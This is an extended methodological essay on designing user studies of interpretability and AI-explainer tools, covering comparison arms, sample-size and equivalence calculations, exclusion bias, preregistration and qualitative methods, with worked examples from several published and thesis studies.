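A good way to test transfer is to compare people who used the tool with people who didn't, on the same new questions. Zhao and colleagues instead compared people's scores on the topic they had studied with their scores on other topics, and counted a non-significant difference as effective transfer. The interactive language-model group met this criterion because its two scores were almost identical, but its score on language models had fallen since the first test, so there was no sign of learning to transfer.

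It is harder still to show that people use what they have learned when they go back to an ordinary chatbot. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often.

Cho, Lincroft, Zhao and their colleagues all tested people in the same session as the lesson. One person in Cho and colleagues' video group found the material clear but hard to retain, and an immediate quiz can't show how much people had forgotten a week later. A retention test repeats the comparison after a delay, using a parallel form of the test. Taking the first test may itself help people remember, so a random half of each arm could take only the later one. Researchers should also report how many people in each arm came back, since those who return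 may be the most motivated.

*Retrieval practice and spaced learning*, a study of Dutch medical students, measured retention as the change in the share of correct answers over time. Its exams let students leave questions blank, so the study reports blank and wrong answers separately. Without those figures, a fall in correct answers could mean either that students had forgotten the material or become less willing to guess.

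### What self-ratings can add

Self-ratings can't replace a test, but they can show whether people recognize what they don't understand. The PatchLens ratings left this unclear. Participants also rated themselves just after the test, so the questions may have changed their view of what they had learned.

Researchers would learn more by asking after each question, "How likely is it that your answer is right?", on a scale from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. They can compare these figures directly with the share of correct answers, without an arbitrary conversion from a five-point scale. Someone who averages 80% confidence and gets 60% right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

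Confidence ratings also help interpret individual answers. A participant who is 25% sure that the "99%" came from checking sources is probably guessing and may only need the lesson again. One who is 95% sure has a misconception that the tutorial needs to address directly.

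## What should the interface be compared with, and how many participants are needed?

Someone who gets nine of 13 questions right after an hour with an interpretability interface may have known eight of the answers beforehand, or might have got ten right after reading a good article. Researchers therefore need a comparison to tell how much the interface helped. Their choice of comparison limits what they can claim and affects how many participants they need. A good interface should beat no lesson by much more than it beats another good lesson, and smaller differences take more people to detect.

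### What each comparison can show

| What the other arm gets | What higher scores with the interface would show | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | People learn something from the interface | Whether an ordinary article would teach as much |
| The same content as static pages | Interactivity adds something to the text and pictures | Which interactive features help |
| A rival tool | The interface as a whole teaches more than the rival as a whole | Which of their many differences is responsible |
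| The same tool with one part removed | The part helps people who have the rest of the tool | Whether the whole tool beats the alternatives |

A control group with no tool is easy to outperform, but it shows how many questions people can answer from general knowledge. A study also needs this group to test whether a tool narrows the gap between novices and experienced users. Its participants should spend the same time on some other task, for the same pay, or they may try less hard.

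If the interface is compared with static pages, researchers have to choose a few pictures from the thousands an interactive display can produce. If they pick the most instructive ones, readers get expert guidance that the tool's users lack. One solution is to record what each tool user does and play the recording to one person in the comparison group, so that both see the same screens but only the tool user controls them.

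A rival tool is the natural comparison for anyone deciding what to recommend. Lincroft and colleagues chose Transformer Explainer because it was the most widely used tool of its kind and no existing tool matched the content of PatchLens. Cho and colleagues chose videos with more than 7.5 million views and a post from the blog that ranked first in a Google search. Learners would otherwise use popular materials, though these may not be the best ones for beginners. Developers also tend to know their own tool better than the rival, and they often write their own tool's guide with the test's learning objectives in mind. Asking the rival's developers to check how the study presents their tool would help.

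Removing one part of a tool comes closest to showing why the tool works. But PatchLens without its patching exercises would be a shorter lesson, so any advantage of the full version might come from the extra time. If the researchers replace the patching exercises with more logit lens exercises, they learn whether patching is a better use of that time than further practice with the logit lens.

### Separating interactivity from explanations

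The ELIA study could not separate the effects of its interactive displays and its AI-written explanations, but a two-by-two design could. Half the participants get interactive displays and half get static ones, and a random half of each group also gets the explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in an invented study.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain from explanations |
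|---|---|---|---|
| Static displays | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Interactive displays | 54 | 70 | +16 |
| Gain from interactivity | +4 | +8 | |

On average, the explanations add 14 percentage points and interactivity adds 6. Researchers who compared only the full tool with plain static displays would find a 20-point difference and might credit most of it to interactivity.

This design is efficient because it uses each participant's score in both comparisons. With 200 participants, researchers can compare the 100 people who had explanations with the 100 who did not, then regroup the same people to compare interactive displays with static ones. If scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 8 points. It would almost certainly detect the effect of the explanations, but it would miss the 6-point effect of interactivity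 more than four times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would take about 350 people. The explanations also help 4 points more when the displays are interactive, but detecting an interaction that small would take about 3,100 people.

The two arms that get explanations should get the same ones, apart from instructions such as "click this cell". This is difficult if users of the interactive version can type their own prompts, because the AI then has to write new explanations on the spot. Giving everyone the same fixed prompts solves the problem, but users then can't try their own, which is one of the main things that interactivity allows. The design also tests only whether explanations help. Testing whether it matters that an AI wrote them would require further arms with explanations written by a person.

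### When one person can try both versions

A within-subjects design saves more participants when each person's two scores are more highly correlated. If the correlation is r, the study needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a between-subjects study. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a quarter as many, though each person has to do two sessions.

The design suits preferences, ratings and tests of whether people read a display correctly, because seeing one display usually has little effect on how someone reads a different one. It works badly for comparing two lessons on the same subject, because people remember what they learned from the first.

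Researchers often have half the participants start with each tool. This balances out tiredness and general practice, but it balances out learning only if equal amounts carry over in both directions. Suppose Transformer Explainer teaches terms that make PatchLens easier to follow, but using PatchLens first doesn't make Transformer Explainer any easier. PatchLens will then look better than it is, because half its users will already have learned those terms. The researchers could use only the scores from the first session, which are free of carry-over, but that would make it a between-subjects study, probably with too few participants.

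Carry-over itself can also be worth studying. Lincroft and colleagues suggest a study in which people use one tool to learn a model's architecture and then another to intervene in the model, to see whether vocabulary from the first helps them interpret the second.

### Equal time and equal guidance

A time limit, such as the 45 minutes that Cho and colleagues allowed, gives participants in every arm the same maximum time, but those in one arm may still spend longer than those in another. Including time as a covariate is the wrong way to correct for this, because the tool may affect how long people stay. If people learn more from a tool because they enjoy it enough to spend another ten minutes on it, adjusting for time removes part of the tool's benefit from the estimated effect.

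It is better to decide when designing the study whether to fix the session length. A fixed 30-minute session measures how much people learn in that time, while letting people stop when they like measures how much they learn when left to themselves. The results can differ, and if participants choose when to stop, researchers should report how long each arm took.

To equalise guidance, one person could write the guides for both tools, with the same objectives, number of exercises and encouragement to try new prompts. If a facilitator is present, as in the ELIA study, they should follow a script and note every question they answer. The notes would show whether people in one arm needed more help.

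### How small a difference can a study detect?

For two arms of n1 and n2 people, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × SD × √(1/n1 + 1/n2)

SD is the standard deviation of scores within each arm, and multiplying it by the square root gives the standard error of the difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for a significant result to be 80% likely.

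Lincroft and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect of 2.20 questions for their study of PatchLens. With 32 people in one arm and 29 in the other, the square root is 0.2564, so their figure implies an SD of about 3.06 questions (2.8 × 3.06 × 0.2564 = 2.20). Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal arms:

n = 2 × (2.8 × SD / difference)²

PatchLens users trailed by 1.22 questions. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 people per arm, more than three times as many as the study had. The table gives the sample sizes needed for other differences on the same test.

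| True difference, out of 13 questions | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 1.22 | 99 |
| 1 | 147 |
| 0.5 | 587 |

The observed 1.22 is a poor basis for planning the next study because it is so uncertain. If the true difference is half as large, a study planned around 1.22 will have only a quarter of the people it needs. Researchers should instead start from the smallest difference that would matter to them and take the SD from an earlier study with a similar test. An SD from a pilot with 30 people can easily be 20% too low, and the main study would then need over 50% more people than planned.

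Unequal arms waste participants. A study with 150 people in one arm and 50 in the other is no better at detecting a difference than one with 75 in each. Adjusting for scores on a knowledge test taken beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the final ones, a study that would have needed 147 people per arm needs about 110. A team that can recruit only 30 people per arm should choose a comparison in which it expects a large difference, such as the tool against no tool, and leave comparisons between similarly good tools to larger studies.

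### Showing that two tools teach equally well

Even if both arms of the PatchLens study had scored the same on average, the 95% interval for the difference would have run from about −1.6 to 1.6 questions, so a tie in a study of that size does not show that two tools teach equally well.

An equivalence test can show that any difference between two conditions is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter. Afterwards, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of one question on either side of zero, an interval from −0.6 to 0.8 questions would establish equivalence.

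The margin should reflect how people will use the result. Teachers might say they would switch tools for one more correct answer in 13 but not for half of one. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to call two tools equivalent. With a margin of three questions, PatchLens and Transformer Explainer would count as equivalent, although three questions are nearly a quarter of the test.

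If two tools are equally good, a study with this test needs about 200 people per arm for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference between them lies within one question of zero. (Many researchers use a 90% interval for this purpose, which lowers the number to about 160.) If one tool is half a question better, which is still inside the margin, the study needs nearly 600 people per arm.

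Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. PatchLens also offers patching, so showing that it teaches general facts nearly as well as Transformer Explainer might be enough. That would only require the lower limit to be above −1, but it was −2.78, so the study does not settle even this weaker claim.

### How exclusions can undo randomisation

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start. If researchers remove people because of something they did after assignment, the remaining groups may differ, since the tool may have influenced who was removed.

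Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that selecting participants by something the treatment could have affected can reverse the apparent effect. In one experiment, an endorsement from Donald Trump lowered support for keeping a judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who thought the judge's politics were close to their own, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. It had made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. Of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals, about a quarter had dropped participants based on something the treatment could have affected.

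Cho and colleagues removed 38 of 128 people (30%) from the Transformer Explainer study. Participants had to answer at least two of three easy questions about the material they were given, such as the range of the temperature slider for those who used the tool. The team also removed people who rushed through the quiz or spent five minutes or less actively using the material. They don't report how many people each arm lost. Each arm ended with exactly 30 people, which is unlikely to happen by chance after so many exclusions, so the team probably kept recruiting until each arm was full. The arms may therefore have lost very different numbers of people.

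Excluding the same number of people from each arm can still distort the result. Suppose 40 people use a tool and 40 watch a video that teaches equally well. In each arm, 30 careful people average 70% on the quiz and 10 careless people average 40%. The check for tool users removes all ten careless people. The check for video viewers asks about a detail that is easy to forget, and removes five careless people and five careful ones. The remaining tool users average 70% and the remaining viewers 65%.

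Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, make the same point using a replication of a survey experiment on support for nuclear strikes. Some people who failed the check had read that conventional weapons would be moderately less effective and took this to mean much less effective. Their misreading was part of how the text influenced them, and including them strengthened the original conclusion. Similarly, a participant who gives up on a confusing interface after four minutes is evidence about the interface, and excluding them from the analysis makes it look better than it is.

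Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate the worst case, in which different people would have failed the check in each arm. Transformer Explainer seemed to beat its rivals by roughly half a standard deviation. If each arm lost 30% of its participants and scores were roughly bell-shaped, the true difference among people who would have passed in either arm could be anywhere from about 0.8 standard deviations in a rival's favour to 1.9 in Transformer Explainer's. The truth is probably much closer to the published result, because careless people would tend to fail whatever material they got, but we can't confirm this from the remaining scores.

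### The six people missing from the PatchLens result

Lincroft and colleagues removed six of the 67 people who finished their study, four of 36 from the PatchLens arm and two of 31 from the other arm. Four of the six had submitted the opening survey repeatedly, changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. One had received two different assignments, and one had finished the final survey in under five minutes. Including all six reduces the difference between the tools from −1.22 questions to −0.54.

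The four missing PatchLens users must have scored well for so few people to make that much difference. The published averages imply that they averaged at least 8.5 correct answers out of 13, even if both missing Transformer Explainer users got none right. If those two scored about as well as guessing would, the four averaged more than ten. The other PatchLens users averaged 7.44. Three of the four had changed their answers about their background, so they may have done well because they knew more about AI than the study allowed.

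The exclusions are easy to defend because the study was about non-experts, and these people had broken its entry rules before they used either tool. Only the rule about finishing the survey in five minutes depended on something the tool could have affected. The paper gives both results, so readers can judge for themselves. It does not report which arms the three people who never completed the final survey were in, or how many others started the study but were not among its 70 approved submissions.

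### Where to put attention checks

Keeping everyone, however, makes a true difference harder to detect. If 30% of the people in each arm pay no attention and learn nothing, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it. This is a serious concern in online studies because people who take them for money have a reason to hurry.

But attention checks misclassify some participants. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalyse an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had taken in the advice, so requiring people to pass all three would exclude some who had. They propose combining three checks to estimate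 the effect among people who actually engaged. This works only if, among people who are equally engaged and have similar backgrounds, passing one check is unrelated to passing another.

The simplest solution is to check attention before assignment, as Montgomery and colleagues recommend. Removing people at that stage can't unbalance the arms. Asking questions early can change how people respond to what follows, a drawback that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2025). That is a real risk with questions about AI, but not with a check like the one planned for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), which tells people to select "Romance" and "Science Fiction" whatever films they like. Researchers can also check equipment at this stage. In *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), people had to pass a sound test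 before assignment, and a study of a browser tool could check that the model loads.

The main analysis should include everyone who took the test, grouped by the arm they were randomly assigned to. Researchers can also report a second analysis that excludes inattentive people. They should invite people who abandon the tool to take the test anyway, and pay them for it, because no analysis can fully replace missing scores. They should also report how many people dropped out of each arm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) does this, reporting that between 1% and 6% of people dropped out of each condition.

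### What to fix in advance

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. For studies like these, it should state the comparison, the main test, the smallest difference that matters, when recruitment stops, which participants the researchers will exclude and how they will treat the scores. Reasonable analyses of the PatchLens data give differences from 0.54 to 1.28 questions. Without a plan, a team could pick the figure it liked best, perhaps without noticing.

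The plan should also cover what to do if the data don't meet the assumptions of the usual statistical method. Lincroft and colleagues had decided beforehand to use a rank-based method for one questionnaire if this happened. It did, and they reported the results of both methods.

Registering an exclusion rule shows that nobody invented it to suit the results, but the rule can still bias the comparison between groups. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) registered a plan to remove anyone who failed a comprehension check on their own condition's instructions. The paper concluded that randomisation had succeeded because the remaining groups of 213 and 242 people had similar expertise, confidence and initial accuracy, but the groups could still differ in something nobody measured. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* took the safer approach of registering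 three versions of its rule, one of which kept all 3,845 people who completed the study after assignment.

### Who takes part

Cho et al. and Lincroft et al. both used Prolific to recruit people who said they were interested in how AI produces text, and paid them $12 for a study of up to an hour. More than half of the participants in the Transformer Explainer study had a bachelor's or master's degree. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among people like these, though they may not be typical of the public.

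Paid participants usually finish an article or a session with an interface, even when boredom or confusion would have made them quit at home. A paid study may therefore understate the advantage of a tool that holds people's attention, or fail to show that most people would give up on a confusing one.

Payment also creates problems during screening. People who failed the PatchLens screening received 14 cents, and a few tried again with different answers. A survey is harder to game if it accepts one attempt per person and doesn't reveal which answers qualify. Participants at home can also ask a chatbot for quiz answers, and only a supervised session reliably prevents this.

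Students are easier to supervise, but they are used to studying, and computer science students like those who tried ELIA are also used to diagrams of software. Their average scores are a poor guide to how other people would do. The difference in scores between two tools may generalize better, unless the higher-scoring tool depends on a skill that other people lack, such as reading a dense grid.

A study of an interface for a profession needs participants from that profession, even if few are available. With 20 auditors in each arm, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It should therefore compare the interface with whatever auditors use now, since they would probably want a large improvement before changing how they work.

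## What do interviews, written answers and usage logs add?

A comprehension score shows how many questions someone got right, but not why they missed the others. In the earlier heatmap example, Anna wrongly thinks "city" influenced the answer most. She may have confused dark with pale, looked at the wrong column, or ignored the colours and picked the word that would have mattered to her. Her wrong answer doesn't show which of these happened, and a designer would fix each problem differently.

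### What each source can show

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work. This is a good way to find where they misread the interface, because people often forget small confusions by the end. But talking slows people down and can change how they work. If the researcher asks "Why did you click that?", participants may come up with a reason they didn't have at the time and become more careful than usual. So it is safer to run think-aloud sessions with a separate small group than with the people whose scores or times the study compares.

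Researchers can use interviews to ask what people wanted to do with a tool but couldn't. The answers rely on memory, and participants may be too polite to criticise a tool in front of its makers. Researchers don't have to build everything users ask for. People who tried the first version of PatchLens wanted to patch several locations at once, but Lincroft and colleagues declined to add this because it would have made the tool conceptually harder.

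Usage logs show what people did, including things they wouldn't think to mention, but they can miss a lot. The PatchLens logs saved one prompt per run, so the second prompt of a patching pair was recorded only if the user also ran it separately. Logs also leave out people's reasons. An interface could ask users what they expect before each patch and save the answer, making each patch a small prediction test. Since people type personal things into chatbots, participants should know beforehand that researchers will read their prompts.

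### Before, alongside and after a study

Qualitative work before a study helps shape the tool and the questions, as the early workshop and the pilot did for PatchLens. For example, the team learned from the pilot that several students did not remember the difference between the logit lens and patching, so they expanded the tutorial. The workshop and pilot participants were philosophy graduate students, while the main study recruited from the general public. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that problems found in one population may not be the ones that matter in another.

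Interviews and written answers help explain study scores. Researchers should collect them both from participants who did well and from those who struggled, or they may mistake habits that both groups share for causes of failure.

When a study produces a surprising result, researchers can ask participants about it afterwards. In the PatchLens study, nine of the 29 Transformer Explainer users never ran a prompt. They may not have noticed the text box, seen no reason to use it, or thought that the task was to watch the animation. Showing a few of them a recording of their own session and asking about it would help distinguish these explanations. Their answers would then need testing on new people, because people can easily find a plausible explanation for a result they already know.

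### Why highlights felt helpful

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, used interviews to explain a disappointing score. Their 30 participants, mostly graduate students, read abstracts of medical articles and judged whether a simple classifier had assigned each article to the right topic, such as surgery or mortality. For 12 articles, participants saw only the abstract and a definition of the topic. For another 12, they also saw the classifier's confidence as a percentage and highlights on the sentences that had influenced it most. Half the participants started with each version. The classifier was wrong about half the articles, so guessing would give 50%.

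Participants were right 63.1% of the time with the features and 60.0% without them, which was not a significant difference. If we treat the 720 decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to +10 points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Participants' ratings changed much more. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose from 3.70 to 5.17, and their rating of how well they could understand the classifier's predictions rose from 3.28 to 5.33.

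In the exit interviews, Qu and colleagues showed participants up to four of their own decisions from each version, some right and some wrong, and asked for their reasons without revealing which were right. Asking about specific decisions is better than asking people how they generally use highlights, though they may still reconstruct their reasons afterwards.

The interviews suggest that the features helped with some articles and hurt with others. Some participants noticed that a highlighted sentence mentioned the topic only as an idea for future research, and correctly rejected the classifier's choice. Others saw relevant words in the highlights and agreed without checking the context. The classifier didn't use context either, so the highlights could lead people into the same mistake. If both happened often, the average effect would be small, but the interviews can't show how often each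 did.

They also revealed misreadings. Twelve of the 30 participants thought that stronger highlighting meant more words about the topic, although a single influential word could be enough to produce it. Qu and colleagues think some people took a confidence near 50% to mean "somewhat confident", even though the introductory video had explained that it meant the system was very unsure.

The figure of 12 is probably too low because it counts only people whose comments revealed the belief, and others may have shared it without mentioning it. To measure how common a misreading is, researchers need to ask every participant the same question.

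### Eight practitioners and a diagnostic toolkit

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed eight people who work on machine learning in companies or universities. They used a toolkit that combines standard tests, quality scores and attribution methods, and lets users compare runs of a model. Four participants checked a model that summarised papers for an imaginary academic search service, and four checked one that simplified them. They thought aloud for about 30 minutes, filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview.

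Seven of the eight participants began with a baseline run before tuning the model or trying more specialised methods, though one of them adjusted the system prompt first. All eight combined several kinds of evidence, such as individual outputs and average scores, before drawing conclusions. Six needed outside help with unfamiliar measures, so they asked a chatbot, looked up a definition or asked the facilitator. Even when participants knew what a measure meant, they often didn't know what to do about a bad result. One participant, who said "I just clicked random stuff," didn't understand why the toolkit separated tests of what a model should know from tests of what it really knows.

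No participant completed a full cycle of forming a suspicion, changing something and testing the result. Beekman blames this mainly on missing features, such as a way to rerun the model on one bad example, and concludes that better support for the whole process matters more than adding methods. The suggestion is sensible, but participants had half an hour with an unfamiliar prototype and the study had no second version to compare it with, so more time might have helped just as much.

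The study also can't show whether anyone's diagnosis was right. One participant used an attribution method and other tests to conclude that the model was poor at understanding meaning and seemed "quite the random guesser". This couldn't be checked because nobody had planted a fault in the models or established what was wrong with them. Building in known problems, as Kaur and colleagues did with their income data, would have let Beekman score the diagnoses and still hear the reasoning behind them.

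Eight people are enough to discover common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight participants, the chance that at least one encounters a given problem is 94% if the problem affects 30% of users, but only 57% if it affects 10%. With 30 participants, as in the study by Qu and colleagues, the chance for the rarer problem rises to 96%. The researcher still has to notice the problem when it occurs.

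Eight people are far too few to measure how common a problem is. Six out of eight is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 93%. Even that interval assumes a random sample, and Beekman recruited through the supervisors' professional contacts. A problem that none of the eight had could still affect three users in ten.

### Coding 183 written answers

Researchers usually compare large numbers of answers by coding them, which means labelling each one with the themes it mentions. The 61 participants in the PatchLens study each answered three open questions, giving 183 answers. One researcher drafted a codebook, a list of codes with definitions, from a random 10% of the answers. Two researchers then coded 21% of all the answers together and added codes where necessary. The final list had 21 themes, such as clutter or unfamiliar terms, and two codes for answers with nothing to classify. An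 answer could receive several codes.

The two researchers then coded all 183 answers independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because an answer can have several codes, the calculation needs a rule for partial agreement. Suppose one researcher codes an answer as "trouble with controls" and the other as both "trouble with controls" and "clutter". MASI, the rule Lincroft and colleagues used, counts this as a third of full agreement.

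The coders' alpha was 0.47, so they disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. Grouping similar codes raised it to 0.58, so some of the disagreement was over closely related codes, but most was not. Researchers usually look for at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

The two then discussed every difference until they agreed, which settled the codes for 107 of the 183 answers. This produced a usable set of codes, but it doesn't show that another pair of researchers would have reached the same set. Testing the codes on a few dozen answers first could have shown which definitions needed rewriting.

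Agreement also varied widely between codes. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for one code at a time, was 0.86 for praise for seeing the model at work and 0.65 for complaints about unfamiliar terms. It was 0.00 for the code for people who struggled at first but found the tool easier over time, as happens when one researcher never uses a code. Kappa is unreliable for rare codes like this one, but the finding that six PatchLens users and only one Transformer Explainer user improved in this way still depends heavily on the researchers' discussion after coding.

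Lincroft and colleagues therefore reported how many people mentioned each theme and ran no significance tests. They also point out that the counts reflect what people chose to write about, which may differ from what they experienced. Someone who found both the controls and the vocabulary difficult might mention only one in a 15-word answer.

They add that the two arms' confidence intervals overlap for every code. The intervals for unfamiliar terms don't seem to overlap, since a standard formula gives about 3% to 24% for PatchLens and 28% to 62% for Transformer Explainer. But with 21 themes to compare, a few large gaps can arise by chance, and the low agreement is reason enough for caution. The paper's abstract makes a less cautious claim from the same counts, that PatchLens users "located their difficulty in the interface rather than the material".

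### When a facilitator helps

Students in the ELIA study often relied on the facilitator, which may partly explain their near-perfect comprehension scores. A facilitator can explain a display, steer someone away from a misreading or keep them going when they would otherwise give up. Facilitators can also affect trust. In the PatchLens workshop, some students said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators, not because of its output.

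Researchers can't measure how much help contributed by comparing people who asked for it with people who didn't. Those who ask are often the most confused, so help could look harmful even if it raised their scores. For a fair comparison, researchers would randomly assign some participants to a facilitator who answers any question and others to one who deals only with technical faults. With 18 students split equally, however, a study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations.

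Standardising the help is more practical in a small study. Qu and colleagues introduced each version of their interface with a video, so everyone got the same explanation. PatchLens has written hints that users open on request, and software can record who opened which hint before answering a question. Live help is still valuable while a tool is in development, because the questions people ask a facilitator show what the interface leaves unexplained.

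### Liking a tool and understanding a model

The usability questionnaire in the PatchLens and Qu studies includes questions about whether people would like to use a system often and whether they find it needlessly complex. Someone can answer both sensibly while wrongly believing that a chatbot looks up its replies in a database, so studies need to measure usability separately from understanding and draw separate conclusions about each.

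Ratings and comprehension scores can also be hard to compare when researchers group them differently. The students who tried ELIA gave its function vector plot a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity and its heatmap a median of 3 for ease of use. Eidt and Feldhus report comprehension scores by level of experience, not by page, so readers can't tell whether students did better on questions about the display they rated higher.

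Putting each score next to what people did and said makes such gaps easier to see.

| Score or rating | What people did | What people said or wrote | How the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens: 57% of answers right, against 67% with Transformer Explainer | 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, against 1 of 29 | 15 of 32 praised seeing the model at work, against 7 of 29 | More exploration and interest, but no sign of more learning |
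| PatchLens: median mental demand of 7, against 8 | Ran 211 prompts of their own, against 27 | 3 of 32 mentioned unfamiliar terms, against 13 of 29 | Lower demand didn't come from trying less, but simpler vocabulary may explain it |
| Qu and colleagues: 63% of decisions right with the features, 60% without | Took about 15 seconds longer per article | Some checked their decisions against the highlights, while others followed them into mistakes | Benefits and harms may have partly cancelled out |
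| Qu and colleagues: predictions rated 5.3 out of 7 for understandability, against 3.3 | Accepted 58–59% of the classifier's topics in both conditions, when half were right | 12 of 30 misunderstood the highlighting | The interviews cast doubt on the rating |
| ELIA: 95% to 100% of answers right | Often relied on the facilitator | Found the heatmap confusing | The score may overstate what people can do alone |
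| Beekman: attractiveness of 1.83, on a scale from −3 to 3 | Six of eight needed outside help | One chose options at random | People liked a toolkit they didn't fully understand |

The interviews help explain the 15 extra seconds in the third row. Judging by the log alone, the features could have confused people or encouraged them to think carefully. When interviewed, participants described working out whether to trust the features, double-checking decisions they had already made, and reading more closely when the classifier's confidence was low.

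Before collecting any data, researchers should draw up the first column and decide which logs and interview questions will go with each score. Otherwise they can easily find a quotation to support whatever the scores turn out to be. If the sources conflict, the comprehension score should normally decide whether people learned more with one tool than another, because it is the only one of these measures with right answers. But if participants misunderstood the questions or a facilitator supplied the answers, the researchers need to fix the test and run it again.
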